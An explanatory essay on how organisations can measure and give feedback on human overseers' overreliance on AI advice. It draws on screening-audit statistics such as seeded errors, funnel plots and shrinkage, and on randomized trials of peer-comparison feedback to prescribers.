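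Ranking people makes the problem worse, because somebody always comes last. If all 200 overseers had a true rate of exactly 30%, about one would still accept 12 or more of the 20 errors by chance, and one or two would accept no more than 1. A rule such as "retrain the bottom 5%" would then retrain ten people because of bad luck. Health plans made the same mistake when they sorted doctors into cost tiers by percentile, ignoring how uncertain each doctor's figure was, according to *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles*. When the researchers used a statistical test instead, almost a third of the doctors moved to a different tier.

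False flags can also make feedback look effective. The 3.3 typical overseers whom the organisation flags by mistake will accept about 6 of the next 20 errors on average, with or without feedback, so their scores will appear to improve by almost half.

### Why natural errors take so long to accumulate

An organisation that does not want to plant errors could use the AI's real errors instead. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, an overseer has to review about 1,000 cases to encounter 20 errors, and someone then has to identify those errors.

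Lung cancer screening shows how long this could take. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes how HLH, which reads about 85% of England's lung screening scans, compares radiologists who report at least 125 scans in a quarter. At that volume, a radiologist working with an AI that errs 2% of the time would see two or three AI errors a quarter and would need two years to see 20. Cancers are also too rare for quarterly comparisons, appearing in only 1% to 1.5% of scans, so HLH tracks how often each radiologist refers people for further assessment. Referrals are frequent enough to measure but only indirectly related to finding cancers.

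Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many mammograms it takes to judge one doctor. They called performance adequate only if the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) met a minimum standard. A doctor with a typical recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) needs 120 mammograms to pass, while one with a typical cancer detection rate needs 2,770, more than most American doctors read in a year.

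The researchers then looked at four doctors over three years. Two of them fell below the minimum for cancer detection in at least one year, but all four were adequate over the three years combined. A manager who checked the figures annually could have sent two competent doctors for retraining. However, the combined figures may describe skills that have since changed.

Burnside and colleagues also had a third category, "uncertain", for doctors whose interval included the minimum standard. A programme for AI overseers needs the same category. Someone who accepts 11 of 20 seeded errors has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 77%, and someone who accepts only 4 has one of roughly 6% to 44%. The second person did well, but the result is still consistent with an ordinary rate of 30%.

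Someone who isn't flagged as an outlier may still be performing poorly, though it is easy to assume otherwise. In 2013 the English health service published results for individual surgeons in ten specialties. In some specialties, surgeons did so few operations each year that the figures were unlikely to reveal one with a high death rate, so a clean record could have falsely reassured patients.

### Case mix

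Longer tests reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct for differences in the cases people handle. Suppose every overseer accepts 20% of obvious AI errors and 60% of subtle ones. Overseer C gets 15 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones, while overseer D gets 5 obvious ones and 15 subtle ones. On average, C will accept 6 of the 20 errors and D will accept 10, even though they are equally skilled. If anyone who accepts 11 or more is flagged as an outlier, C has a 1% chance of being flagged and D has a 41% chance.

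HLH had this problem with its referral rates. Babar and colleagues found that a radiologist could follow the screening protocol correctly and still exceed the national limit, because the people screened at some sites have more abnormalities. HLH takes formal action only when a radiologist exceeds the limit in two consecutive quarters, which reduces false alarms caused by chance. If each quarter carries a 5% risk of a false alarm and the quarters are independent, the risk of two in a row is 0.25%. But the rule doesn't protect a radiologist who always reads for a site with sicker patients, because they will exceed the limit again for the same reason.

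**Random assignment** of cases prevents systematic differences in case mix, so no overseer consistently gets harder cases, and the remaining differences even out over time. It is practical for a shared queue of similar scans or customer emails, but much less so where specialists take the cases that suit them.

**A common test set** gives everyone the same cases with the same advice, so neither can explain differences between overseers' results. However, people may behave differently in a test, and the cases may be closer to one person's daily work than to another's.

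**Statistical adjustment** compares a person's result with what a typical colleague would have achieved on the same cases. D accepted 10 errors and a typical colleague would also have accepted 10, so D's adjusted result is average. For hospital audits, HQIP recommends adjusting for known, measurable patient characteristics, such as age and severity of illness. For AI oversight, the equivalents might be the type of error, its subtlety and the difficulty of the image. An organisation should adjust only for things the overseer doesn't control. If it adjusted for review speed, for example, it would excuse people who miss errors because they rush.

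Adjustment depends on whether someone recorded the right characteristics, and it never removes all the unfairness. *Outlier classification performance of risk adjustment methods when profiling multiple providers* (Brakenhoff, Roes and colleagues, 2018) calls adjustment essential for comparing healthcare providers but warns that misclassification is not uncommon and can have grave consequences.

### Shrinkage and funnel plots

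Two further techniques stop small samples from producing extreme results. Shrinkage moves each person's result towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less data:

estimate = group average + *w* × (own result − group average)

The weight *w* is the true variation between people divided by the sum of that variation and the variation due to chance. In the organisation of 200, overseers accept 31.5% of errors on average. For an overseer who accepts 11 of 20 errors (55%), *w* is about 0.29 and the estimated acceptance rate is 38%. If the overseer had accepted 55 of 100, *w* would be 0.67 and the estimate 47%.

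Shrinkage makes false flags less likely, but it also hides real outliers who have handled few cases. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* compared methods on hospital deaths and found that models with shrinkage identified fewer outliers than models without it. Shrinkage suits a programme that imposes penalties better than one that offers coaching, since an hour of unnecessary coaching does little harm.

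A funnel plot adjusts the threshold instead of the results. Each person is a dot, with the number of cases along the bottom and the result up the side. Curved lines mark the limits of chance variation and get closer together as the number of cases grows. For the invented organisation, the upper alert line would be at 61% for people with 10 errors, 52% for people with 20 and 41% for people with 100. The plot lets a manager compare people who have seen different numbers of errors without ranking them.

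With 1,000 errors, the alert line would fall to 34%, and the programme would flag someone who accepted 35% of them. The difference would probably be real but too small to matter. HQIP gives the same warning about large hospitals. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from REF, the UK's assessment of university research, describes a partial solution proposed by David Spiegelhalter, the British statistician who helped develop funnel plots. The limits can allow for imperfect adjustment for case mix, so that the funnel stops narrowing at high volumes.

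### PERFORMS and other shared tests

UK breast screening has tested its mammogram readers on shared sets of cases for more than 30 years. In this scheme, called PERFORMS, readers all judge the same 60 cases, a mixture of normal scans, benign findings and difficult cancers. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, say that every UK breast screening reader must take part and that new sets appear twice a year. The organisers choose cases whose diagnosis has been confirmed by biopsy or years of follow-up. Readers see their results on each case as soon as they finish the set, and later see how they compare with readers across the country.

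PERFORMS flags a reader as an outlier if their cancer detection falls below the lower quartile by more than one and a half times the interquartile range, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles. If the middle half of readers found between 80% and 90% of the cancers, the threshold would be 65%. PERFORMS applies the same rule to a measure of overall accuracy, which also takes false alarms into account. The rule doesn't flag a fixed share of readers. If scores followed a bell curve, it would flag only three or four readers in 1,000, and if everyone scored about the same, it might flag nobody.

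A bad result on the test weakly predicts worse performance at work. Among 452 readers in England between 2013 and 2016, the 56 who had been outliers at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for the rest. That is one fewer cancer found for every 1,400 women screened, which is an important difference for a screening programme. Across all readers, though, the correlation between cancer detection on the test and at work was only 0.18, so test scores explained about 3% of the variation in real results. Some of the mismatch comes from sampling error in the real results, and some probably comes from readers behaving differently when no patient is involved.

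The health service therefore uses the test alongside other evidence. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2024) requires a yearly comparison of test results with real-life data, and readers discuss their own figures at their annual appraisal.

Lung screening has a newer scheme, PERFECTS. NHS England's *Quality assurance standards prepared for the lung cancer screening programme* (2019) requires radiologists to complete 100 exercises each year, which take four to six hours, to keep reading scans for the programme. Babar and colleagues describe two grades of outlier, based on how many standard deviations a radiologist is from the mean. A mild outlier may only need monitoring at the next round, while a severe one may have to retake the test and discuss the result with the responsible radiologist.

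Neither scheme measures overreliance, because neither was designed to test how readers respond to wrong AI advice. An AI version could use the same structure, with errors seeded into some of the cases. It would also need plenty of cases where the AI is right, because otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. PERFORMS dealt with a similar imbalance in 2021, when its organisers added an optional set of cases focused on avoiding false alarms because unnecessary recalls were rising in the screening programme. Chen and colleagues report that the recall rate was significantly lower in the test round afterwards, although they had no control group.

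A small organisation may wonder whether it has enough staff for a comparison. Dong, Chen and Gale (2011), in *Early identification of substandard breast screening performers*, drew small random groups of readers from a past round of PERFORMS and estimated the low-performance threshold from each. Estimates from groups of only 10 readers came close to the real threshold. But these were random samples from a national pool, whereas ten people in one department have often trained together and may share bad habits.

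### Average colleague, best performers or fixed standard

The average is the easiest comparator to calculate and explain, but it depends on who the colleagues are. Michalopoulou reports that 110 readers from six countries took a PERFORMS test and found 73.6% of the cancers on average, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points. Because scores varied so much, a reader in that group who missed half the cancers would be only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, far too close to it to trigger an alert.

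Using the best performers as the benchmark sets a more ambitious target. The next section looks at whether this leads to more improvement, using feedback trials and a Cochrane review of them. On a short test, however, the best performers are partly the luckiest. In the organisation of 200, the best tenth on a 20-error test would accept about 13% of wrong advice on average, although nearly all of them have a true rate of 30%. Their colleagues would be aiming for a result that even the top group could not repeat. An organisation can avoid this by choosing the top group on one set of errors and calculating the benchmark from their results on another, or by shrinking everyone's results towards the average first.

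A fixed standard doesn't change when the group's average does, and it can flag more or fewer people than a standard based on that average. NHS England wants fewer than 7% of scans to lead to a referral for lung nodules. None of HLH's 136 radiologists exceeded that limit in 2025–26, but a limit set at two standard deviations above the group's average, about 4.5%, would have flagged five of them. For incidental findings, such as signs of heart disease, the national limit of 8% was stricter. It flagged ten radiologists, while a limit of 9%, close to two standard deviations above the average, would have flagged six.

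Babar and colleagues suggest that the 7% limit has become too lenient. They may be right, but the data are not enough to tell, because nobody knew which referrals were correct. They acknowledge that they therefore have to assume that moving closer to the average means making better decisions. The five radiologists with the most nodule referrals might be overcautious, or they might be finding cancers that others miss. With seeded errors, an organisation can judge people against the right answer instead of the majority.

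The organisation still has to decide how many errors an overseer may miss. One sensible starting point is how well people do without the AI. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, for example, mammogram readers found far more of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked alone than when they used it. If people catch fewer errors of a certain kind with the AI than without it, they are relying on it too much for that kind of error. The organisation can measure this by having some staff judge the test cases unaided. It may need a stricter standard than unaided performance where a missed error could kill someone.

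### When everyone defers too much

Comparison with a peer average cannot detect overreliance that the whole group shares. Suppose all 200 overseers accept 60% of wrong advice. The average is then 60%, and the alert threshold on a 20-error test rises to 17 accepted errors. The programme would flag about three people, all by chance, and would tell roughly half of the rest that they were better than average.

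Overreliance could realistically be the norm among overseers. When readers in the eye-tracking study had the AI's help, they missed most of the cancers that it had missed, so a typical reader would have matched the average and seen no reason to change. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, the testers who refused the dangerous command were the outliers. Ivers and Foy explain that people who receive a reassuring comparison usually carry on as before because they are satisfied with their result.

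A fixed standard reveals shared overreliance because it doesn't depend on what colleagues do. If most of the group falls short, singling out individuals makes little sense, and the organisation should look at the tool or the workload instead. Detecting shared overreliance also takes far less data per person than ranking individuals does. If 200 overseers each judge the same 20 seeded errors, their 4,000 decisions are enough to estimate precisely how often the group misses those errors. The main uncertainty is then whether the 20 errors resemble the ones the AI makes in practice.

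### The boomerang effect

A peer average can also make good performers worse. In a classic 2007 study, Schultz and colleagues left messages at about 290 California homes comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Households above the average cut back, but those below it started using more, which psychologists call the boomerang effect. For some homes, chosen at random, the researchers added a handwritten smiling face if the household was below the average or a frowning one if it was above. The increase almost disappeared among low users who received the smiling face.

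Chance could explain some of the rise among low users, since an unusually low month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But this would have affected both groups of low users equally, so the difference between them suggests that the message mattered. Low users who learned the average apparently felt they could use more, unless the message also included a sign of approval.

An overseer who accepts 10% of wrong advice and learns that colleagues accept 30% might draw the same conclusion and check less carefully. The comparison with electricity isn't exact, because people can use more power simply by choosing to, and professionals have reasons for catching errors that households lack for saving energy. Still, medical readers seem to adapt to those around them. An opinion article in RAD Magazine's *Mammography reading* notes that recall rates differ greatly between screening units in England,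 and readers who move to another unit sometimes shift their own rate to match.

HLH's results can be interpreted in the same way. Its new radiologists' referral rates moved towards the company average as they gained experience, which Babar and colleagues attribute to effective feedback. But smaller samples at the beginning would also produce a wide spread that narrows later. And if the feedback did cause the change, it may have made good performers worse as well as correcting bad ones, since we cannot tell from the data whether the radiologists were learning or just conforming.

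The simplest protection is to leave the average out of reports to people who already do better than average. They could see the fixed standard or the best performers' results instead, with a clear message that their own result is good.

### Does learning that others use AI change behaviour?

The boomerang effect concerns how people respond to learning what is normal, and a few experiments have tested this with AI. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Alexander and colleagues, in which seeing that others used an algorithm increased people's own use more than learning how accurate it was. If this is generally true, telling staff that their colleagues rely on an AI could increase reliance whether or not it is warranted.

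Kornowicz and colleagues' own experiment measured feelings about using AI. They asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market report. In the story, the newcomer saw that colleagues, or a manager, usually consulted either a senior analyst or an AI tool. The newcomer then consulted one of the two, and the client disliked the report. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would regret the choice.

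When consulting the analyst was normal, participants who had "used" the AI reported 1.14 points more regret than those who had asked the analyst. When using the AI was normal, the difference fell to about 0.62 points. Whether colleagues or the manager set the example made no significant difference. Going against the norm increased regret on average, but the figures show that almost all of the increase came from people who used AI when others didn't. The researchers had expected an increase in both directions, but asking the analyst when everyone else used AI added hardly any regret.

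This suggests that a norm in favour of AI makes using it feel safer but doesn't make avoiding it feel much riskier. The evidence is limited because participants didn't choose whether to use the AI, and regret in an imagined situation may not predict what people do at work. Kornowicz and colleagues were building on an earlier experiment by Bogard and Shu, in which the norm had a stronger effect. When the algorithm was the normal choice in that experiment, people regretted using it less than using human judgment.

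Neither experiment tested whether people accepted wrong advice, but together with Alexander's result, the two experiments are a good reason not to show overseers their colleagues' overall acceptance rates. If a radiologist who accepts 90% of an AI's suggestions learns that colleagues accept 96%, the easiest way to fit in is to agree more often, including when the AI is wrong. Comparing how often people accept wrong advice avoids this pressure to agree, as long as the report also shows how often each person rejects correct advice.

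### Which comparators and thresholds can be defended

A programme needs to compare an overseer with both a fixed standard and their colleagues before it acts. The standard shows whether the overseer lets through too many errors, and the comparison with colleagues shows whether the cause is likely to be the person or the system. An overseer who misses the standard when most colleagues meet it may need help. If everyone misses it, the cause is probably the tool, the training or the time available. There is usually no reason to intervene when an overseer does worse than colleagues but comfortably meets the standard.

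How strong the evidence should be depends on what the organisation plans to do with it.

| Use | Comparator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback for learning | Fixed standard, with the peer average shown only to those who do worse than it | None, but show the margin of error |
| Offer of coaching | Fixed standard and colleagues on the same test | Below the standard and past the alert level |
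| Compulsory training or double-checking of work | The same | Past the alert level in two separate tests, then confirmed by a review of real cases |
| Changes to the tool or workload | Fixed standard based on unaided performance | Pooled result for the whole group falls short |

Private feedback can often be wrong without doing much harm, because a recipient who was flagged by bad luck loses only a few minutes. Coaching takes more time, but with 20 seeded errors about seven in ten flags in the invented organisation would be correct, which is good enough for an offer that people can decline. Compulsory measures need the second test, which removes almost all flags due to luck, and also a check for other explanations. HLH provides a model for that check, in which an expert rereads a radiologist's last 25 cases of the kind that caused concern after the radiologist has exceeded a limit twice.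 This measure is still rough, because an agreement rate of 80% on 25 cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

HQIP's procedure for hospitals adds a right of reply. Before confirming an alarm, the audit team checks its own data and analysis, then gives the hospital's lead clinician the figures and 25 working days to point out errors or offer an explanation. HQIP's *What are outliers?* describes a flag as a starting point for investigation, not a definitive judgement. An individual overseer has more to lose than a hospital and is judged on far fewer cases, so they should get at least the same chance to respond.

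None of these thresholds would justify using the scores to decide pay, promotion or dismissal. Even PERFORMS, with decades of development and carefully chosen cases, only weakly predicts how well individuals perform at work. No comparable scheme has yet shown that a person's response to seeded AI errors predicts how many real AI errors they will miss.

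## Feeding the comparison back: what randomized trials show

An organisation with figures it trusts still has to get people to change. Audit and feedback usually changes behaviour a little, and sometimes not at all. *Audit and feedback*, published in June 2026 by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, is the largest review of the evidence. It covers 292 randomized trials from searches that ended in June 2020. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of the trials. The most common targets were prescribing (47% of trials) and test ordering (35%), and feedback worked about equally well for both.

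### How large the effect usually is

In 177 trials, Cochrane could compare how often professionals followed recommended practice with and without feedback. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, so doctors who would otherwise follow a guideline in 60% of cases would follow it in about 63%. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of them showed no gain or a loss. The pooled mean was higher, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

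A few very large gains can pull the mean this far above the median. Suppose seven trials find gains of 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 30 points. The median, or middle value, is 3, but the gain of 30 pulls the mean up to 7. Cochrane also gave larger trials more weight in calculating the mean, and adjusted for trials that reported several outcomes.

The median and the range around it are more useful to an organisation that wants to know what to expect from one ordinary programme. The mean is more useful to a health ministry that runs many programmes and cares about the total. The interval of 4.1 to 8.2 describes only the uncertainty about the mean, not the likely range for a single programme.

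Neither figure isolates the effect of feedback, let alone peer comparison, because 56% of the study groups also received education and 15% received reminders. Gains were larger in trials that added more such components and in trials where people had been performing poorly. Cochrane rated the evidence for the mean effect as moderately certain and judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

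### Which kinds of feedback did best

Cochrane found that effects were larger when recipients saw their own results instead of their team's, and when the comparator was a benchmark or the best performers. Comparison with the average of all colleagues had no significant effect. Effects were also larger when feedback came with discussion, an action plan and a local champion the recipient already knew. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, the opposite of what the reviewers expected.

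These findings come from meta-regression, which relates the size of each trial's effect to the trial's features. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because nobody assigned the features at random. Researchers who recruit a local champion may also have more money or more motivated hospitals. The result for repetition could easily be misleading too, because researchers may send more reports when they expect resistance, and a long trial gives an early gain time to fade.

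A head-to-head trial avoids this problem by randomly giving people one of two versions of the feedback. According to Cochrane, such trials show that feedback works better with peer comparison than without any comparison, and better when it helps recipients find the most important cases and act on them. Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues (2024) cite two further results in *Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing*. In an Australian trial, feedback with peer comparison and a graph did best, cutting antibiotic prescribing by 12%. In a Scottish trial, three reports in a year worked no better than two.

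The evidence therefore supports including some comparison fairly strongly. It is weaker for using the best performers rather than the average colleague, because in Cochrane's review that finding comes from the meta-regression. Comparing people with the best performers is still a sensible default, since comparing them with the average reassures about half of them.

### Monthly emails in Boston and Los Angeles

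The best-known trial of peer comparison, published in 2016, involved 248 volunteer clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Meeker and colleagues wanted the clinicians to stop prescribing antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza, which antibiotics don't cure. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, covers both the trial and a follow-up.

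Every clinician received some education about prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned practices to any combination of three interventions, or to none, for 18 months:

- **Suggested alternatives:** the computer offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification:** the computer asked clinicians to type a reason for the antibiotic into the patient's record.
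- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received a monthly email that set their rate of inappropriate prescribing beside the rates of the colleagues who had the lowest.

| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | At month 18 | Change beyond controls, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
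| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Inappropriate prescribing in the peer comparison practices fell by about four fifths. But it also fell by 11 percentage points in the control practices, so roughly two thirds of the improvement would probably have happened without the emails. The remaining 5.2-point drop is still good evidence for peer comparison, because the control practices received the same education and the researchers adjusted for the other two interventions.

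The controls may have improved for several reasons besides the education. Jeffrey Gerber, a paediatrician whose editorial appears in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important*, notes that the controls knew someone was monitoring their prescribing and may have cut back, consciously or not. If so, the trial understated the effect the interventions would have in practices that weren't already being monitored. Prescribing was also on a long downward trend, and the control practices' rate fell further in the year after the trial, from 14.2% to 11.8%.

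The trial's pilot shows the risk of judging a programme without controls. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% from one year to the next, but the fall was not significantly associated with any of the three interventions. The pilot was small and could have missed a real effect. Still, a manager who had sent peer comparison emails to everyone and tracked only the overall rate would have credited the emails with the whole drop.

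### Letters to prescribers

In a trial published in 2016, England's chief medical officer wrote to general practitioners whose practices prescribed a lot of antibiotics and told them that most practices in their area prescribed fewer. Over the next six months, their practices prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics than similar practices that received no letter. The letter also recommended specific actions and came from a prominent figure. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, it is impossible to tell how much each part contributed. By 2018 such letters were standard practice in England, and *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* describes national trials that tested new versions against the existing one.

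One of two large trials in Ontario, Canada, involved 3,465 physicians in the highest quarter for antibiotic prescribing. A single letter about the length of antibiotic courses, with a peer comparison, reduced prescribing by 5%, according to the NHS's short summary of the trial, *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians*.

The other trial, by Schwartz and colleagues, also included physicians with ordinary prescribing rates. About 4,000 physicians received a letter in January 2022 and the same letter again in February, while about 1,000 received none. The letter showed each recipient's rate of antibiotic prescribing to patients aged 65 and over beside the median rate in the province. It also gave, as an achievable target, the rate that the lowest-prescribing quarter of physicians had reached. Three senior medical figures signed the letter, which included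 advice on treatment and on talking to patients.

Over the next six months, physicians who received the letter wrote 56.0 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 visits, compared with 59.4 among the controls. After adjustment, this was a reduction of 5%, or about one fewer prescription in every 300 visits. Prescriptions for conditions that rarely or never need antibiotics fell by 11%, and courses longer than seven days fell by 15%. Earlier work by the same group had estimated that the average physician could safely prescribe at least 24% fewer antibiotics, so the letter achieved about a fifth of that reduction.

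The trial's 95% confidence interval, a reduction of 4% to 6%, looks too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if every prescription were independent, but each physician wrote many prescriptions, and physicians varied enormously in their prescribing. A rough calculation from the spread among physicians gives an interval of about 1% to 10%. Adjusting for each physician's earlier prescribing would narrow this, though probably not to 4% to 6%. The letter very likely reduced prescribing, but the size of the reduction is less certain than reported.

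In the same trial, Schwartz and colleagues also tested two changes to the letter. Half of the recipients saw figures adjusted for their patients' age, sex, income and illnesses, because physicians often object that their patients are different. Half saw a graphic about the harms of antibiotics. Neither change helped, and physicians with adjusted figures prescribed about 1% more than those with unadjusted ones. A programme that singles people out still needs to adjust its figures, even if adjustment doesn't make a general letter more persuasive.

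The letter also affected patients it did not mention. In *Spillover From an Intervention on Antibiotic Prescribing for Family Physicians*, Saqib, Ivers and colleagues (2025) used pharmacy data to count antibiotic prescriptions for people of all ages. In the year of the letter, physicians who received it wrote 7% fewer prescriptions than the controls, and 9% fewer for girls under 18. The researchers planned this analysis after the trial ended, and some of their data were projected from a sample of pharmacies. Still, the results suggest that recipients changed a general habit instead of only improving the number on the report.

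Saqib and colleagues also grouped physicians by how many antibiotics they had previously prescribed. Prescribing fell by 7% among the lowest third and 5% among the highest, so there was no sign of the boomerang effect. The target may have protected against it, because even a physician below the median could see that many colleagues prescribed less. The grouping is imperfect, since some physicians had low counts only because they saw few patients.

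Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, estimated that the letter cost 5.50 Canadian dollars per physician and returned 8.82 dollars for every dollar spent. They found no sign that more patients suffered because a physician held back a necessary antibiotic. But their estimate of the difference in hospital costs from undertreatment was very imprecise, ranging from a saving of about 10,500 dollars per physician to an extra cost of about 9,700. Peer comparison also lowered physicians' job satisfaction in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

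### Asking the highest prescribers for reasons

A trial in rural China found a much larger effect. It covered 25 township hospitals, which provide primary care, and aimed to reduce antibiotic prescribing for children with colds and similar infections. In half of the hospitals, doctors received guidelines and training in how to talk to parents, and parents received leaflets and watched videos in the waiting room. These hospitals also began to review prescribing at monthly staff meetings. Ivers and Foy report that doctors in the top 10% for antibiotic prescribing were identified at the meetings and asked to explain why they had not followed the guidelines.

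In six months, the share of these children who were prescribed antibiotics fell from 82% to 40% in the hospitals with the programme, and from 75% to 70% in the others. The adjusted effect was a reduction of 29 percentage points, more than ten times Cochrane's median. The effect was this large partly because prescribing started so high, whereas a practice that prescribes unnecessary antibiotics to 20% of patients can cut that figure by at most 20 points.

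Nobody knows how much of the effect came from having to give reasons. It plausibly helped, since typing a reason into the record cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 points in the accountable justification arm in Boston and Los Angeles. But giving reasons in a meeting with colleagues is very different from typing them into a box on a screen, and the Chinese doctors and parents also received a good deal of teaching. Calling on the top 10% also has the usual drawback of a ranking.

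### What happens when the feedback stops

Linder and colleagues followed the Boston and Los Angeles clinicians for 12 months after the interventions ended. CIDRAP reports that inappropriate prescribing rose in all three intervention groups, including from 4.8% to 6.3% with peer comparison and from 6.1% to 10.2% with accountable justification. By the end of the year, only the peer comparison group was still significantly below the controls. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have noticed when the computer prompts stopped but not when the emails did, or that careful prescribing had become part of how they saw themselves.

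The remaining gap was 5.5 points, but the peer comparison practices had already been 4.2 points below the controls before the trial began, which is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to the emails. The relative change was larger, with their rate falling from about four fifths of the control rate to about half. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from analyses with different adjustments.

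Other studies have found more fading. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 29 practices that had an education session and peer comparison feedback. They prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before the feedback, 23.0% during it and 28.9% over the 14 months after it stopped. About half of the reduction remained, but the study had no control group, so some of the change could have other causes. Linder and colleagues also mention an earlier trial of audit and feedback on antibiotics in which prescribing returned to its original level. In Ontario, by contrast, the two mailings still had an effect a year later, when prescribing to older patients was 4% below that of controls.

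Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2019) followed up the Chinese trial too, in the 14 hospitals of one county (*Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing*). In the hospitals with the programme, the antibiotic prescribing rate fell from 84% to 37% after six months, then rose to 54% a year after the researchers left. In the control hospitals, it stayed at about 75%. The remaining reduction is impressive, but it doesn't show that the effect outlasts the feedback, because the hospitals kept the review meetings as part of their routine. Interviews with staff suggested that weaker supervision may have contributed to the later rise.

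Given these results, permanent feedback is a better plan than a single campaign, as Linder and colleagues also concluded. Cochrane's finding that repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects doesn't contradict this, since repetition may be needed to maintain a gain even if it doesn't increase it.

### Trials that found no effect

The most prominent failure is a nationwide Swiss trial of feedback to physicians with high antibiotic prescription rates. *Personalized prescription feedback to reduce antibiotic overuse in primary care* (Hemkens, Saccilotto and colleagues, 2016) sets out the plan for the trial, with 2,900 physicians, and *Effectiveness of clinical dashboards as audit and feedback*, a systematic review, reports the result. Over two years, physicians who received feedback prescribed 1.73% fewer antibiotics than the controls, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence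 interval from 5.07% fewer to 1.72% more).

A second Swiss trial, with mailings every three months, also failed to reduce overall prescribing. *Antibiotic prescription monitoring and feedback in primary care in Switzerland* describes the age of the data as a possible weakness. Insurance records took about six months to process, so physicians were reading about prescriptions from roughly nine months earlier. But old data cannot be the whole explanation, because the newest figures in the successful Ontario letter were almost 11 months old. Swiss doctors also prescribe few antibiotics by European standards, which probably left less to correct.

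The Swiss and Canadian results may also differ less than they seem to. The interval for the 2,900 Swiss physicians just includes a 5% reduction, the effect in Ontario, and a true reduction of 2% or 3% would be compatible with both the Swiss trial and a realistic interval for the Canadian one. Other null results are even less informative. In a trial of 573 clinicians from the same review of dashboards, the interval ran from a 30% reduction in the odds of prescribing an antibiotic to a 40% increase. The review also includes a successful trial, in which feedback to 2,566 dentists cut antibiotic prescribing by 5.7%.

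In one trial, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, sent letters to doctors who prescribed far more controlled substances, such as opioids, than their colleagues did. The letters had no detectable effect. In a later, larger trial, it sent up to three letters to heavy prescribers of the antipsychotic quetiapine. Over nine months, they prescribed 11% less of it than doctors who had received a letter about something else. The quetiapine letters compared doctors with their colleagues but also warned that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing, and a warning from the organisation that pays the bills could change behaviour without any comparison.

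### What separates the successes from the failures

The best-supported explanation is that feedback has more effect when there is more room for improvement. Cochrane found larger effects where performance was initially worse, and the very large effect in China fits that pattern. Whether recipients can make the change themselves also matters. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, England, that combined quarterly feedback with educational visits and computer support. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, but diabetes control, which depends on patients as well as doctors, did not improve.

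Successful programmes also tended to include more than numbers. *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards to optimize prescribing in general practice*, a review, found a significant effect in three of the eight antibiotic studies, and all three included education. Nearly every successful programme described here suggested a specific action, such as prescribing a shorter course or a different drug. In most of them, recipients could tell which decisions were wrong, because the guidelines are clear that colds do not need antibiotics.

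The sender may also matter. Officials with national or provincial authority signed the letters in England and Ontario. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania emailed doctors about cholesterol-lowering drugs, few took much notice, and some said informally that this may have been because the message came from the research team rather than their own managers. But the trials differ in so many ways at once that all of these explanations, except room for improvement, are plausible but have little evidence behind them.

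### How much comes from the comparison itself

The Pennsylvania trial, called PRESCRIBE, is one of the few that tested peer comparison as an addition to another intervention. Patel, Kurtzman and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of an Automated Patient Dashboard Using Active Choice and Peer Comparison*, randomized 96 primary care physicians to three groups. One group carried on as usual. Physicians in the other two received an email with a link to a list of their patients who met the guidelines for cholesterol-lowering statins but had never been prescribed one. For each patient, they could choose a statin or decline and give a reason.

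For one of these two groups, the email also included a comparison that depended on the physician's performance. Physicians below the median saw the median rate, those between the median and the top tenth saw the top performers' rate, and those in the top tenth received congratulations and no comparison. This gives 90% of physicians a better rate to aim for and guards against the boomerang effect.

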